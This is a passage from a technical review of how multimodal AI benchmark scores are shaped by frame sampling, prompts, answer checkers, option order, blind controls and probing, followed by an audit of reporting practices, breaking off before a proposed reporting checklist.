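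A score from very few frames can understate what a model could do with better input. It can also overstate how much the model understood from those frames, because the model may guess when they lack the evidence it needs. In *V2P-Bench*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated how often models guessed by telling them to decline when they couldn't reach a conclusion. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimate rose from 8.0% with 128 frames to 18.7% with four. For long videos, it was 33.8% with four frames.

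### When extra frames hurt

Extra frames can distract a model, but the average score often doesn't show this harm because the same frames help on other questions. When Sun and colleagues doubled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's budget from 128 to 256 frames on 786 questions, the model lost 23 correct answers and gained 18, so its score fell by only 0.6 points.

Across four models and four sets of questions, 12.5% to 25.5% of questions were answered correctly with fewer frames but incorrectly with more, up to 64. This overstates the harm from adding frames, because the lowest setting was no frames at all, and some of the correct answers there were lucky guesses. The choice of frames also mattered. Of 69 questions that went wrong at 64 frames, 20 came right under a different rule for choosing the 64 frames, and 49 stayed wrong under every rule tried.

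At high frame budgets, adding frames can raise one model's score and lower another's, even within the same family. In *SENRI*, going from 512 to 1,024 frames raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 43.8% to 46.8% but lowered the scores of the other three Qwen models. *VideoOdyssey* (2026) uses videos that average 109 minutes, so 64 frames are about 102 seconds apart and 128 frames about 51. The larger budget raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score by 2.5 points and lowered that of the omni-modal Qwen3-Omni-30B by the same amount. With frames this far apart, the extra ones may often add irrelevant material without capturing the relevant event.

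Comparing scores on a whole video and on only its relevant part helps separate distraction from missing evidence. Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?*, using 1,304 questions about quick sequences of actions. The relevant segments average 3 minutes and the full videos average 45. At one frame per second, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 64.8% on the segments and 56.2% on the full videos. The model saw the relevant part at the same frame rate both times, so the loss of 8.6 points comes from the roughly 2,500 extra frames and the need to find the right part among them. The segment score may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same model to write the reference answers from those segments.

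Their results for Qwen2.5-VL show a different pattern:

| Input | Frames | Frames per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant segment | 180 | 1 | 56.4% |
| Relevant segment | 45 | 0.25 | 53.2% |
| Full video | 768 | about 0.28 | 52.5% |

Showing Qwen the full video instead of only the relevant segment, at nearly the same frame density, lowers its score by only 0.7 points. Sampling the segment more sparsely lowers it by 3.2. Most of Qwen's shortfall on long videos therefore comes from having too few frames of the relevant segment, and a larger frame budget or a better choice of frames could help. Gemini's shortfall comes mostly from the extra footage, so it would benefit from seeing less of the video.

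### When the frame selector does part of the work

A *frame selector* is a program that chooses frames by their content instead of at regular time intervals. Some selectors don't use the question and instead pick frames that differ from one another or seem important. Brkic and colleagues tested two such selectors, MaxInfo and CSTA, which each picked up to 96 frames from a pool of 1,000. All four small models scored higher on Video-MME with uniform sampling than with either selector. On MVBench, MaxInfo raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 64.3% to 68.4%, which would put it first among the four models instead of third. The selectors also made the tests three to five times slower.

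Other selectors choose frames based on the question. If someone asks what a cashier did after dropping a coin, the selector looks for frames with a cashier or a coin. *Improving Video Question Answering through query-based frame selection* (Patil and Jolly, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy by up to 4% over uniform sampling, with the answering models unchanged.

Finding the relevant moment is part of understanding a long video, so when a separate program finds it, the score measures the program and the model together. That score is right for someone who will use both, and it also shows what the model can do once it has suitable frames. But it overstates how well the model handles raw video on its own.

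The gain also depends on how well the selector suits the benchmark. *MetaSampling* (2026) describes a method for trimming the set of frames that existing selectors choose. In its best case, the answering model gained 3.35 points with 18.6% fewer frames, but when the trimmed and untrimmed versions used the same number of frames, the average gain was only 0.27 points. On the brief events in Moment-Video, two question-based selectors gave no consistent improvement over uniform sampling. One reason is that they missed more events. Uniform sampling caught 582 of 609, while the selectors caught 559 to 567.

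A model can also select its own frames. Qu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL view a sparse sample of the video, name the parts that seemed relevant and then answer from a denser sample of those parts. It scored 52.2% with about 225 frames, almost the same as the 52.5% it scored with 768 uniform frames. This score mostly reflects the model's own ability to find the evidence, although a small image encoder helped choose the first sample. Testing a model with uniform frames, its own selection and the annotated segment would show how many errors come from poor searching and how many from misreading the frames it finds. Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.4% on the annotated segment at the same density, so better searching could add about four points, but the model would still answer about 44% of questions incorrectly.

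## How much of a score comes from the prompt and the answer checker?

A model can lose a point for a correct answer because the answer checker rejects its wording. Suppose a question asks whether a picture contains a dog, and the model correctly replies, "Yes, there is a dog." A rule that accepts only "yes" marks this reply wrong. If the prompt had asked for a single word, the model would probably have scored the point without perceiving the picture any better.

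A prompt can also change the answer itself. To keep the two effects apart, let a be the share of replies that are really correct, m the share of correct replies that the checker rejects, and f the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Then

measured score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

A new prompt can change the model's real accuracy, a, or it can change m and f, which depend on how well the replies suit the checker. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these changed.

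### The same replies under two checkers

Lee and colleagues separated the effects of the prompt and the answer checker with OmniEvaluator, their system for running benchmarks from several harnesses. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni on five image benchmarks in both lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit. In each harness, they first used the benchmark's own answer-format instruction, then replaced it with "Please Answer the question in an appropriate format." They scored every set of replies twice, once with the harness's own rule and once with a *verifier*, a small language model that judges whether a reply is correct in meaning. The table gives the 7B model's scores on four of the benchmarks.

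| Benchmark | Checker | lmms-eval, own instruction | lmms-eval, general instruction | VLMEvalKit, own instruction | VLMEvalKit, general instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Rule | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| POPE | Verifier | 88.4 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| OCRBench | Rule | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| OCRBench | Verifier | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| MMStar | Rule | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
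| MMStar | Verifier | 61.5 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| RealWorldQA | Rule | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| RealWorldQA | Verifier | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the instruction to keep the answer short, the 7B model's score in lmms-eval fell from 88.4 to 0.0. The model had begun to answer in full sentences, such as "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image", and the scoring rule rejected them. Poor perception can't explain a zero, since a model that guessed would get some of the questions right. The 3B model fell only to 59.2 under the same rule and prompt, so it appeared to beat the 7B model by 59 points. The verifier's scores for the two models differed by less than two points, and its scores for all four runs (each model with and without the instruction) were within 4.4 points of each other.

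On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the two harnesses' scores differ by more than 50 points even when both use the benchmark's own instruction. The verifier scores the replies from both at about 85, which suggests they were about equally good. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the rules each harness uses to read the replies.

The 7B model's loss on MMStar has a different cause. In lmms-eval, the general instruction lowered its score by 14.8 points under the rule and 13.5 under the verifier. If the model had kept giving correct answers in an unexpected form, the verifier should have accepted most of them, as it did on POPE. The verifier recovered only 1.3 points, so the model probably gave fewer correct answers. The 3B model lost 6.1 points under the rule but only 1.5 under the verifier, which suggests that most of its loss came from the format of its answers.

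The general instruction lowered the 7B model's score by only one point in VLMEvalKit, so it can't be harmful in itself. Something else in lmms-eval's prompt or settings must have contributed. Both checkers would also reject a reply that ended before giving an answer, so only the raw replies could show whether the model chose wrong options or none at all.

### What the verifier can and can't judge

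The verifier is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, small enough to run without a graphics processor. It reads the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, then writes a short explanation and a verdict of 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues trained it on replies from 16 models to 155 benchmarks, using several commercial models to label the replies right or wrong. On 1,566 human-checked examples, its verdict was correct 85.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the same model before training and 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge they tested.

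An error rate of 15% could distort a comparison. If the verifier misjudged right and wrong replies equally often, m and f would both be 0.15, and

measured score = 0.15 + 0.7a

A real difference of 10 points between two models would then be measured as 7. The errors are probably rarer on simple replies, because the test examples deliberately included many disputed cases. On RealWorldQA, for example, scores from the verifier and the rules differ by no more than 0.2 points.

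Some of the verifier's errors come from accepting answers it should reject. On one POPE question with the reference answer "yes", the model returned only a tag marking the position of a bottle. The verifier accepted this as correct, although the tag may imply that there is a bottle but doesn't answer the question.

The verifier also has no access to the image or audio and can't run programs. On MBPP, a text-only programming benchmark, 50.4% of the 7B model's programs passed their tests, but the verifier accepted 86.5%. It probably accepted many programs that looked right but didn't work, although the harness may also have failed to extract some working ones. On the speech benchmark LibriSpeech, the 7B model got fewer words wrong than the 3B model (2.3% against 2.6%) but had a lower verifier score (63.5 against 71.2). The verifier passes or fails a whole transcript, so it doesn't distinguish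 one wrong word from ten.

For multiple-choice questions, a careful rule can work better than a model that judges meaning. The text-only study *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) stopped using a model as judge for such questions after human checks showed that the judge accepted too many answers. The study returned to extracting the option letter, with a fallback for replies that contained only a letter on the first line. This method failed to find an answer in only 1.5% of 345,600 replies.

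### How much the wording matters

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten vision-language models with 61 prompts on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MVBench. Some prompts changed only the layout or the wording of the instruction. Others contained bad grammar, the threat of a penalty or the promise of a $100 tip. Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some combinations of model and prompt.

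Most of this change in scores probably came from the models giving different answers rather than from extraction errors. In a manual check of MMStar replies, the extracted letter matched the one a person would infer in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o.

The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were the most sensitive. The researchers sorted the prompts into 15 categories and set a threshold at the median amount of variation. Both proprietary models exceeded it in every category, while most of the eight open models did so in only six. Ismithdeen and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models follow instructions more closely. In support of this, a prompt to act as a careless student cut their accuracy to about half of what they achieved with the simplest prompt. Sensitivity that comes from following instructions isn't necessarily a weakness.

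The proprietary models also did worse when told to give only a letter and better when allowed to reason in writing. Even in direct mode, a prompt can allow or suppress this reasoning, which explains part of the models' sensitivity to wording.

The open models' scores sometimes varied with the prompt too. InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% on MMStar with the simplest prompt but averaged 43.6% across the prompts, after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. They also excluded any score below 80% of the model's baseline when averaging each prompt's effect on open models, so those averages leave out the worst failures.

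Prompt wording can also change a ranking. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% with the simplest prompt, but GPT-4o led by 57.8% to 57.0% on the trimmed average.

The prompt still strongly affects newer models' scores. *ActionLens* (2026) tested three prompts on the same 1,194 video questions. Qwen3.5-27B scored 65.9% when it answered directly, 62.9% when asked to think step by step and 56.2% when asked to plan before solving. The planning prompt lowered its score on questions about interactions from 76.4% to 39.6%, but raised it on questions about gaze from 39.6% to 46.0%. The harness extracted a valid option from every reply, so missing answers can't explain these differences.

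Format instructions can force a model into wrong answers. On EmoNet-Face-HQ, a benchmark of generated portraits that psychology experts rated for 40 emotions, the standard prompt required a rating above zero for exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three had to invent ratings for 22 others. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, rescored the benchmark's published results with kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the five emotions that experts agreed on most, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with this prompt and 0.432 with one that removed the requirement and added worked examples. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. A better parser couldn't have raised the first score, because the invented ratings were in the model's replies.

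Hallmen and colleagues also asked eleven open models one yes/no question per emotion and used the probability of "yes" in place of a written rating. Average kappa rose from 0.425 to 0.553. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest from using the probability. With each of three wordings of the question, every model's kappa stayed above that between two experts. But the method depends on using the experts' ratings of other images to convert the probabilities to their 0–7 scale. Without that conversion, the gain was only 0.021.

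### The order of the options

The order of the answer options is also part of the prompt. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) tested four audio models on all 24 orders of four options. On MMAU, Kimi-Audio's score ranged from 58.9% to 71.1% and averaged 63.8%. The benchmark's original order gave the highest score. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 68.1% but answered only 49% of the questions correctly in every order.

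Rewording the wrong options had a larger effect. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 63.0% on MMAU with the original wording and as low as 27.1% with reworded options. The reworded options tended to be longer, and all four models were more likely to choose the correct option when it was the longest, so the drop may partly reflect a tendency to pick long answers.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, placed the correct answer in the same position for every question. Depending on that position, accuracy varied by about 5% for the least affected of their six audio models and by nearly 24% for Phi-4-Multimodal, which favoured A and avoided D. Ordinary reordering changes accuracy less because it usually leaves correct answers spread over several letters, so gains at one letter offset losses at another. In the MMAU questions they used, A was correct 38% of the time and D only 13%, which raises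 the score of a model that favours A.

Taking a majority vote over all 24 orders raised Gemini-2.0-Flash from 74.2% to 75.7% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 74.0% to 78.0%, putting Qwen ahead. Lin and colleagues recommend such voting as a remedy. It removes much of the preference for particular positions, but it also gives the model 24 attempts, so the result isn't comparable with a single-run score.

Two newer studies found that the order of answer options affects some models much more than others, and that it doesn't always change which model scores higher. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) shuffled six options for eight open omni-modal models. On the benchmark's misleading questions, five models' scores changed by at most 2 points, while Qwen3-Omni's fell by 11.2. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reordered the options in six cases where a small vision-language model had beaten a larger one. The size of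 the lead changed, but the smaller model stayed ahead in all 11 reorderings.

### How to find format failures

An evaluator should start by reading a sample of raw replies from each model and prompt, including some that the checker accepted. The first to read are those from tasks where a model scored far below chance. One task in *HumanPhys* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to track a hidden light by the shadows on a person's body and the floor. Random guesses score 53.5%, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 2.8%, even though it came second of twelve models at judging where people were looking. The benchmark gives unreadable replies zero, and this task's answer is a sequence, so the model probably failed to produce a complete sequence in the right form.

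The next step is to count the replies without a readable answer and sort them by cause. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) reports such a count for 1,440 replies that should have been in JSON, a structured text format. Of these, 897 were valid, and simple repairs could recover another 269. Of the rest, 72 were cut off by the token limit, 121 were unreadable for other reasons, and 81 failed because of errors in the online service, which are not evidence about the models' abilities.

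The researchers then fixed how one model, Gemini 3 Flash, generated and returned its replies. The share of readable replies rose from 20.8% to 99.3%, and the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.168 to 0.788 on the same items. Dividing the score by the readable share gives about 0.81 before the fix and 0.79 after. The readable replies were therefore about as good as before, and nearly all of the gain came from having more of them.

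A checker can read almost every reply and still mark correct answers wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on text-only tasks and compared a standard rule for checking answers with another model's labels, which agreed with people 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the rule lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 23.8 points. Replies it couldn't parse accounted for 0.5 points, and the rest came from replies where it found an answer but wrongly failed to match it to the correct one. The model fell about 18 places in the ranking.

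The opposite error also happens. Hallmen and colleagues describe replies that ran out of tokens while the model was still repeating the list of options. The parser recorded one of those options as the answer.

The evaluator should therefore score the same saved replies with a second checker. Running the model again would produce new replies and mix changes in the answers with changes in the scoring. In *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical scans, a rule first reads the answers inside the requested tags, and a language model then looks for answers elsewhere in the reply. The language model never alters a value that the rule has read, so it can recover a missing answer but can't correct a misread one. A full check has to rescore every reply.

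Finally, someone has to read the replies on which the checkers disagree. Suppose that a rule accepts 60 replies out of 100 and a verifier accepts 78, with 58 in common. Only the verifier accepts 20 replies and only the rule accepts 2, so they disagree on 22. If a person finds that 16 of the 20 and 1 of the 2 are correct, the corrected score is 58 + 16 + 1 = 75%, provided that a sample of the other replies shows no errors shared by both checkers. The rule had rejected 16 correct replies and accepted one wrong one. The remaining 25 replies are wrong regardless of format.

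## How can an evaluator tell hidden ability from missing ability, and both from guessing?

A model can pick the right option without using the picture, or get a question wrong after taking in everything it needed. Even when the answers are scored correctly, the score doesn't reveal either problem. Evaluators test for guessing by withholding part of the input, usually the picture or the sound. They look for hidden ability by offering the model help, such as an easier version of the task, its own notes or extra training.

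### Scores that survive without the picture

A *blind control* is a run with the image, video or sound removed. In the coloured-cube experiment, the researchers removed the images from all thirteen tasks and reran three models in direct mode. Some scores fell sharply, such as Qwen3.5-27B's score for counting the different colours, which dropped from 45.2% to 0%. But on a yes/no task about the symmetry of silhouettes, each model's score was exactly the same with and without images, and the three models' scores ranged from 56% to 58%.

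Without images, the models mostly gave the same answer to every question in a task. When asked how many floors of the object were visible, all three models always answered three, which was right 43% of the time. A *constant-answer baseline* is the score a model would get by always giving the most common correct answer, and an evaluator can calculate it from the answer key alone. Over the thirteen tasks, this baseline averaged 36.7%, compared with 51.5% for the best model and 70.0% for people.

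Evaluators need this baseline as well as the blind control, because a blind score depends on which fixed answer the model happens to give. One task asks whether any column of cubes is taller than a certain height:

| Model | With images | Without images | Constant-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 83.0% | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 78.0% | 23.0% | 77.0% |

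With images, Qwen scores 12.6 points above the constant-answer baseline, Gemma 6.0 and GLM 1.0. Subtracting each model's blind score instead would make images appear to help Gemma by 60 points and Qwen by only 13, though Qwen scores higher with images. This is because Qwen always gave the common answer when blind, while the other two models always gave the rare one.

A model that scores near the constant-answer baseline may still be able to do the task. GLM could score 78% by nearly always giving the common answer, or by being right 78% of the time on both kinds of object, which would show ability. Scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately would distinguish the two.

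The layout of the options can also give answers away. As a deliberate test, the researchers turned the question "How many cubes are there?" into multiple choice, with five numbers in ascending order and the correct one always third:

| Model | Open question, with images | Multiple choice, with images | Multiple choice, without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.8% | 91.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 35.0% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
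| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.2% | 80.0% | 86.8% |

Gemma scored 100% without images by choosing the third option every time, and scored lower when given the images of the cubes. Shuffling the options would stop the correct answer from always being third, but it would still be the middle number of the five, so an evaluator should also vary how many of the wrong options are smaller than the correct one.

Evaluators have to run the blind control in the same thinking mode they used for the score they are checking. Turning thinking on lowered the three models' average blind score on this multiple-choice test from 80.9% to 55.3%, because they chose the third option less consistently.

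Even a properly run blind control shows only what a model can do without the input. A model might score well without the picture and still use it when it is there. If the blind score is at chance, an above-chance score with the input must depend on something in that input, but this could be a single informative frame rather than the sequence of events the question is about.

### Removing questions that need no video

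Benchmark authors can use blind controls to discard questions that models can answer without the visual input. To build Meta-Video, Jahagirdar and colleagues replaced every frame with a black one and gave the questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They dropped any question that at least two of the three models answered correctly.

This filter also removes some good questions by chance. If three models guess independently among four options,

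chance that at least two are right = 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16%

Losing a sixth of the good questions does little harm if there are plenty. But the filter also selects questions that these three models tend to guess wrong. By the same arithmetic, each model's blind guesses are right on only about 17% of the remaining questions, instead of 25%. If one of these models repeats its blind guess when the real frames don't help, it will score below chance on those questions, while an unrelated model won't. Jahagirdar and colleagues compare five models, including the three used for filtering, so the comparison may slightly understate those three models' ability.

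After filtering, random guessing scores 20.3% on Meta-Video and always choosing option B scores 23.3%, assuming an answer of 0 to the few numerical questions in both cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 24.8% with four frames, only 1.5 points above always choosing B. It scored 40.8% with 128 frames, so its low score with four frames was mostly due to missing frames rather than missing ability.

### Replacing an input instead of removing it

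A model may respond oddly to a missing picture, for instance by reporting zero colours. Al Nazi and colleagues avoid this by replacing one input with content that contradicts the others. Each question is about something familiar, such as a barking dog, that appears in a video, a sound recording and a written description. People identified the subject from any one of the three about 93% to 95% of the time.

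Replacing the text lowered the accuracy of ten omni-modal models by an average of 19.5 points. Replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing the sound had almost no effect. The models therefore relied mostly on text, even though people found all three inputs about equally informative.

This test measures reliance rather than ability. A model that can recognise a bell sound might still answer "dog" because the video and text both indicate a dog. To find out whether it can recognise the bell, the evaluator has to give it the sound alone.

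### Help from captions, crops and tools

A score can also be inflated when something outside the model does part of the work. GPT-4o-mini can't take sound directly, so Al Nazi and colleagues tested it by having a separate audio model describe each recording in words. They mark its results as not comparable with those of models that process the sound themselves. The results are valid for the two models together, but they don't measure GPT-4o-mini's native ability.

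*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such descriptions can add. When four small omni-modal models received descriptions written by the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B along with the original inputs, their average score rose from 34.2% to 39.8%. In another test, accurate reference descriptions of the sound raised the average score of two Gemma 4 models from 24.3% to 40.8%. Such gains may partly reflect perception that the tested model lacks.

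Cropping an image can remove an obstacle by enlarging a label that the software had shrunk too small to read, but it can also do part of the task, because someone has to decide which part of the picture to enlarge. Suppose a model scores 50% on whole images, 58% on the same images at higher resolution, 60% when it chooses its own crops and 75% when a person chooses them. The first eight points come from sharper detail, and the 15 points between 60% and 75% come from the person choosing better crops than the model did.

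Tools can replace perception altogether. A model that can run programs might count the pixels of each colour instead of judging the colours by sight. In the coloured-cube experiment, GPT-5 examined crops and pixel values in seven of the reasoning traces the researchers read, and four of those ended in a correct answer. The traces came from the chat app, but the benchmark scores came through the API, so the scores may not include the same help. An evaluator can measure how much tools contribute by running the same questions with and without them, keeping everything else fixed.

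### Letting the model use its own notes

Descriptions are better evidence of hidden ability when the tested model writes them itself. In An and colleagues' main method, the model first describes the sound or pictures it is given, then answers with both the input and the description available. Both steps use the same weights, so no other model's perception can contribute. They report an average gain of 7.29% across seven models.

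The table gives scores on OmniBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that combine pictures and sound. An and colleagues also gave four of the models a chance to correct their first answer, to control for the extra computation.

| Model | First answer | Second chance | With its own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.4% | 24.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27.1% | 31.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.8% | 44.2% | 49.6% |
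| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.6% | 48.1% | 51.7% |
| OmniVinci | 36.8% | not given | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Instruct | 51.6% | not given | 52.6% |

The models improved on their first answers, but the gains don't clearly show hidden ability. OmniBench questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, and Gemma 4 E2B's first score was below that. Some of its replies were probably unreadable, so asking for a description may have helped partly by producing a clearer answer.

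The largest gains also seem to depend on writing the description and the answer in a single reply. The two Gemma models averaged 27.7% and the two Qwen2.5 models 45.7% when they described the sound in one step and answered in another. They scored about the same on a second attempt without any description, at 28.0% and 46.1%. In a single reply, the model has the question as input while it writes the description, so the method resembles ordinary written reasoning.

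Results with thinking on support this interpretation. In a separate test of the two Gemma models, thinking alone raised E2B from 23.7% to 36.1% and E4B from 34.0% to 42.0%. Adding a description then raised E2B by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.6 without thinking, and E4B by only 0.3, compared with 8.0. (An and colleagues report 2.3 points for E4B with thinking, but their scores of 42.0% and 42.3% differ by 0.3.) The description therefore seems to bring out much the same ability as thinking does.

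Replacing an input with the model's own description of it usually lowered the score, presumably because the description left out details. The two Qwen2.5 models fell from 45.2% to 39.2% when descriptions replaced the pictures, and to 42.6% when they replaced the sound. The Gemma models also did worse without the pictures, but replacing the sound with descriptions raised their average from 24.3% to 29.7%, so they evidently used their own descriptions better than the recordings.

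An and colleagues also compare the models' knowledge of the content with their answers, but they measure knowledge more leniently. They credit a model with knowledge if its description mentions at least one key element of a reference description. A model might therefore get credit for noticing a woman's voice even if it missed the words that the question depends on. This lenient standard accounts for some of the gap between measured knowledge and correct answers.

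### Reading the model's internal data

If no prompt helps, researchers can train a probe on the model's internal activations to look for the missing information. In the coloured-cube experiment, they did this for the task of counting an object's cubes of each colour. People rarely get these counts wrong, so the pictures contain enough information, but Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for only 3.0% of objects.

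The researchers trained a probe on 800 other objects, using the image data that the vision encoder passes to the language model. The probe recovered all the colour counts for 65.0% of the 100 test objects. With data from Gemma4-31B's vision encoder, the same kind of probe recovered them for 44.7%, compared with 4.0% for the model itself. These results show that the encoders preserve much of the necessary information, so most of the failure must happen later.

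The researchers then *fine-tuned* Qwen (trained it further on a specific task) using the same 800 objects. They changed only the language model and left the vision encoder as it was. Qwen's score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%.

Both methods may teach the skill instead of revealing it. A classifier trained on the pixels of the original image might also learn to recover the colour counts, even though an image file cannot count. If the model could already do the task and only needed to be shown what was wanted, a few examples should have been enough, but the probe recovered all the counts for 28.0% of objects after training on 200 examples, 49.7% after 400 and 65.0% after 800.

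Fine-tuning probably taught the Qwen model to combine the two views, since the original model could already count colours and write the answer in the required form. When the original model was shown the same cubes as separate flat tiles, its score rose to 52.4% without any training. Most of its remaining errors came from calling one gold tile yellow, and treating those two colours as the same raised the score to 89.8%. With the three-dimensional objects, it reported an average of 14.9 cubes when the actual average was 11.4, perhaps because it counted cubes twice if they appeared in both views.

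The objection is therefore largely right about the model as supplied. Its 3.0% score is a fair measure of what ordinary users would get on this task, and asking about one colour at a time didn't help. But the fine-tuned score matters to a safety evaluator because, as METR notes, other people may train the model further.

Evaluators can check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself by training the same kind of probe on raw pixels, or on an encoder with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, its success is little evidence of ability in the model. Shuffling the training answers, as the researchers did for their simpler probes, rules out luck but doesn't rule out that the probe learned the task from its training examples.

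A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing. The simpler probes averaged the data from each picture and trained on only about 80 objects at a time. They recovered all the counts for at most 3.5% of objects, and the researchers could have concluded from this that the information was missing.

The clearest sign of hidden ability came after fine-tuning. When the researchers asked the model which colours were most common, it answered correctly for 35.0% of objects when given the pictures and 74.2% when given its own colour counts as text. For objects whose counts were entirely correct, it scored 40.8% from the pictures and 99.4% from the text. The model could produce the counts and work out the answer from them, but it didn't reliably do both when asked only the final question. Asking for the counts first would bring out this ability without further training or outside help.

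### From results to a verdict

An evaluator should repeat the blind control after any change that raises the score. Turning the cube-counting question into multiple choice raised Gemma4-31B's score from 35% to 78%, but the blind score in that format was 100%, which shows that the new format made the answer available without counting. The gain is therefore not evidence that the change released a suppressed ability.

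The verdicts below also depend on what the score is meant to measure.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The score is well above the blind and constant-answer baselines, nearly all replies are complete and readable, and reasonable changes of setting barely affect it | Measured |
| The score is low although people succeed with the same input, the replies are readable, and neither simpler questions nor better settings help | Measured, for the settings tried |
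| The score rises when the evaluator removes an obstacle or gives the model its own notes, and the blind score doesn't rise with it | Suppressed |
| The model does about as well without the input, or gives nearly the same answer to every question | Inflated, as a measure of perception |
| The score depends on another model's captions, crops chosen by a person, or tools | Inflated as a measure of native ability, but measured for the complete system |
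| No prompt helps, but fine-tuning does | Suppressed if the target includes further training, otherwise measured |
| No prompt helps, but a probe recovers the information | Undetermined, because the probe may have learned the skill itself |
| No prompt helps, and a probe fails too | Undetermined, because a better probe might succeed |
| Many replies are unfinished or unreadable, or the test has too few questions to distinguish the score from guessing | Undetermined |

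## What must a report state so that others can repeat the comparison?

Researchers who test reasoning models usually don't state whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found this information in 111 of 524 full-text articles (21.2%) and in 23 of 1,044 abstracts (2.2%). Readers of the other articles can't tell whether a score was measured with reasoning on or off. On Game2Real-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol's scores with and without reasoning differed by more than 40 points.

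Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, to select papers from their titles and abstracts. It kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result. For 4,766 of these, it could also search the full text for the settings.

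| What the article states | Share of full-text articles |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable model setting | 1.2% |

The rate for each setting counts only articles where that setting applies, so an article about a model without tools doesn't lower the rate for tool use. The share of articles that state every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

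The full-text figure of 21.2% is a better measure of disclosure than the abstract figure of 2.2%, because abstracts have little room for settings. The abstract figure is also sensitive to labeling errors. If the language model mislabeled just 1% of the abstracts that don't mention reasoning mode, those errors would account for about 10 of the 23 abstracts counted as mentioning it. The two figures also cover different models, since only the full-text count includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

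Even the full-text figure may not describe current practice. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of only a quarter of the papers, and these included too many from medicine and too few from 2026, when disclosure was more common. They estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers on two main topics. The audit also doesn't show that any undisclosed setting changed a conclusion.

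The audit probably understates how much reports of multimodal tests leave out, because none of the settings it counts concerns frames, image resolution or sound. A video study could report every setting on the list without giving its frame budget. An article also counts as reporting its prompting strategy if it describes the prompt without printing it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical studies in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

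The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over two editions, according to the 2026 AI Index that Gringras and Salahshoor cite. Some published scores still come with the essential details of how they were measured. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, is reported as an average of 25 trials at the "Thinking Max" setting.

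Gringras and Salahshoor use that result to illustrate how much a score could depend on unreported details. They estimate that nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and supporting software, would reduce the score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The estimate is weak because the three steps based on direct measurements also switch to an older model, and the other six are interpolated from other tests.

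### A checklist, a card and a record

Medical journals already have reporting guidelines for AI. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials, and TRIPOD-LLM covers prediction models that use language models. Neither covers the most common kind of study in the audit, in which researchers take an existing model and test it on a task. To fill this gap, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items:

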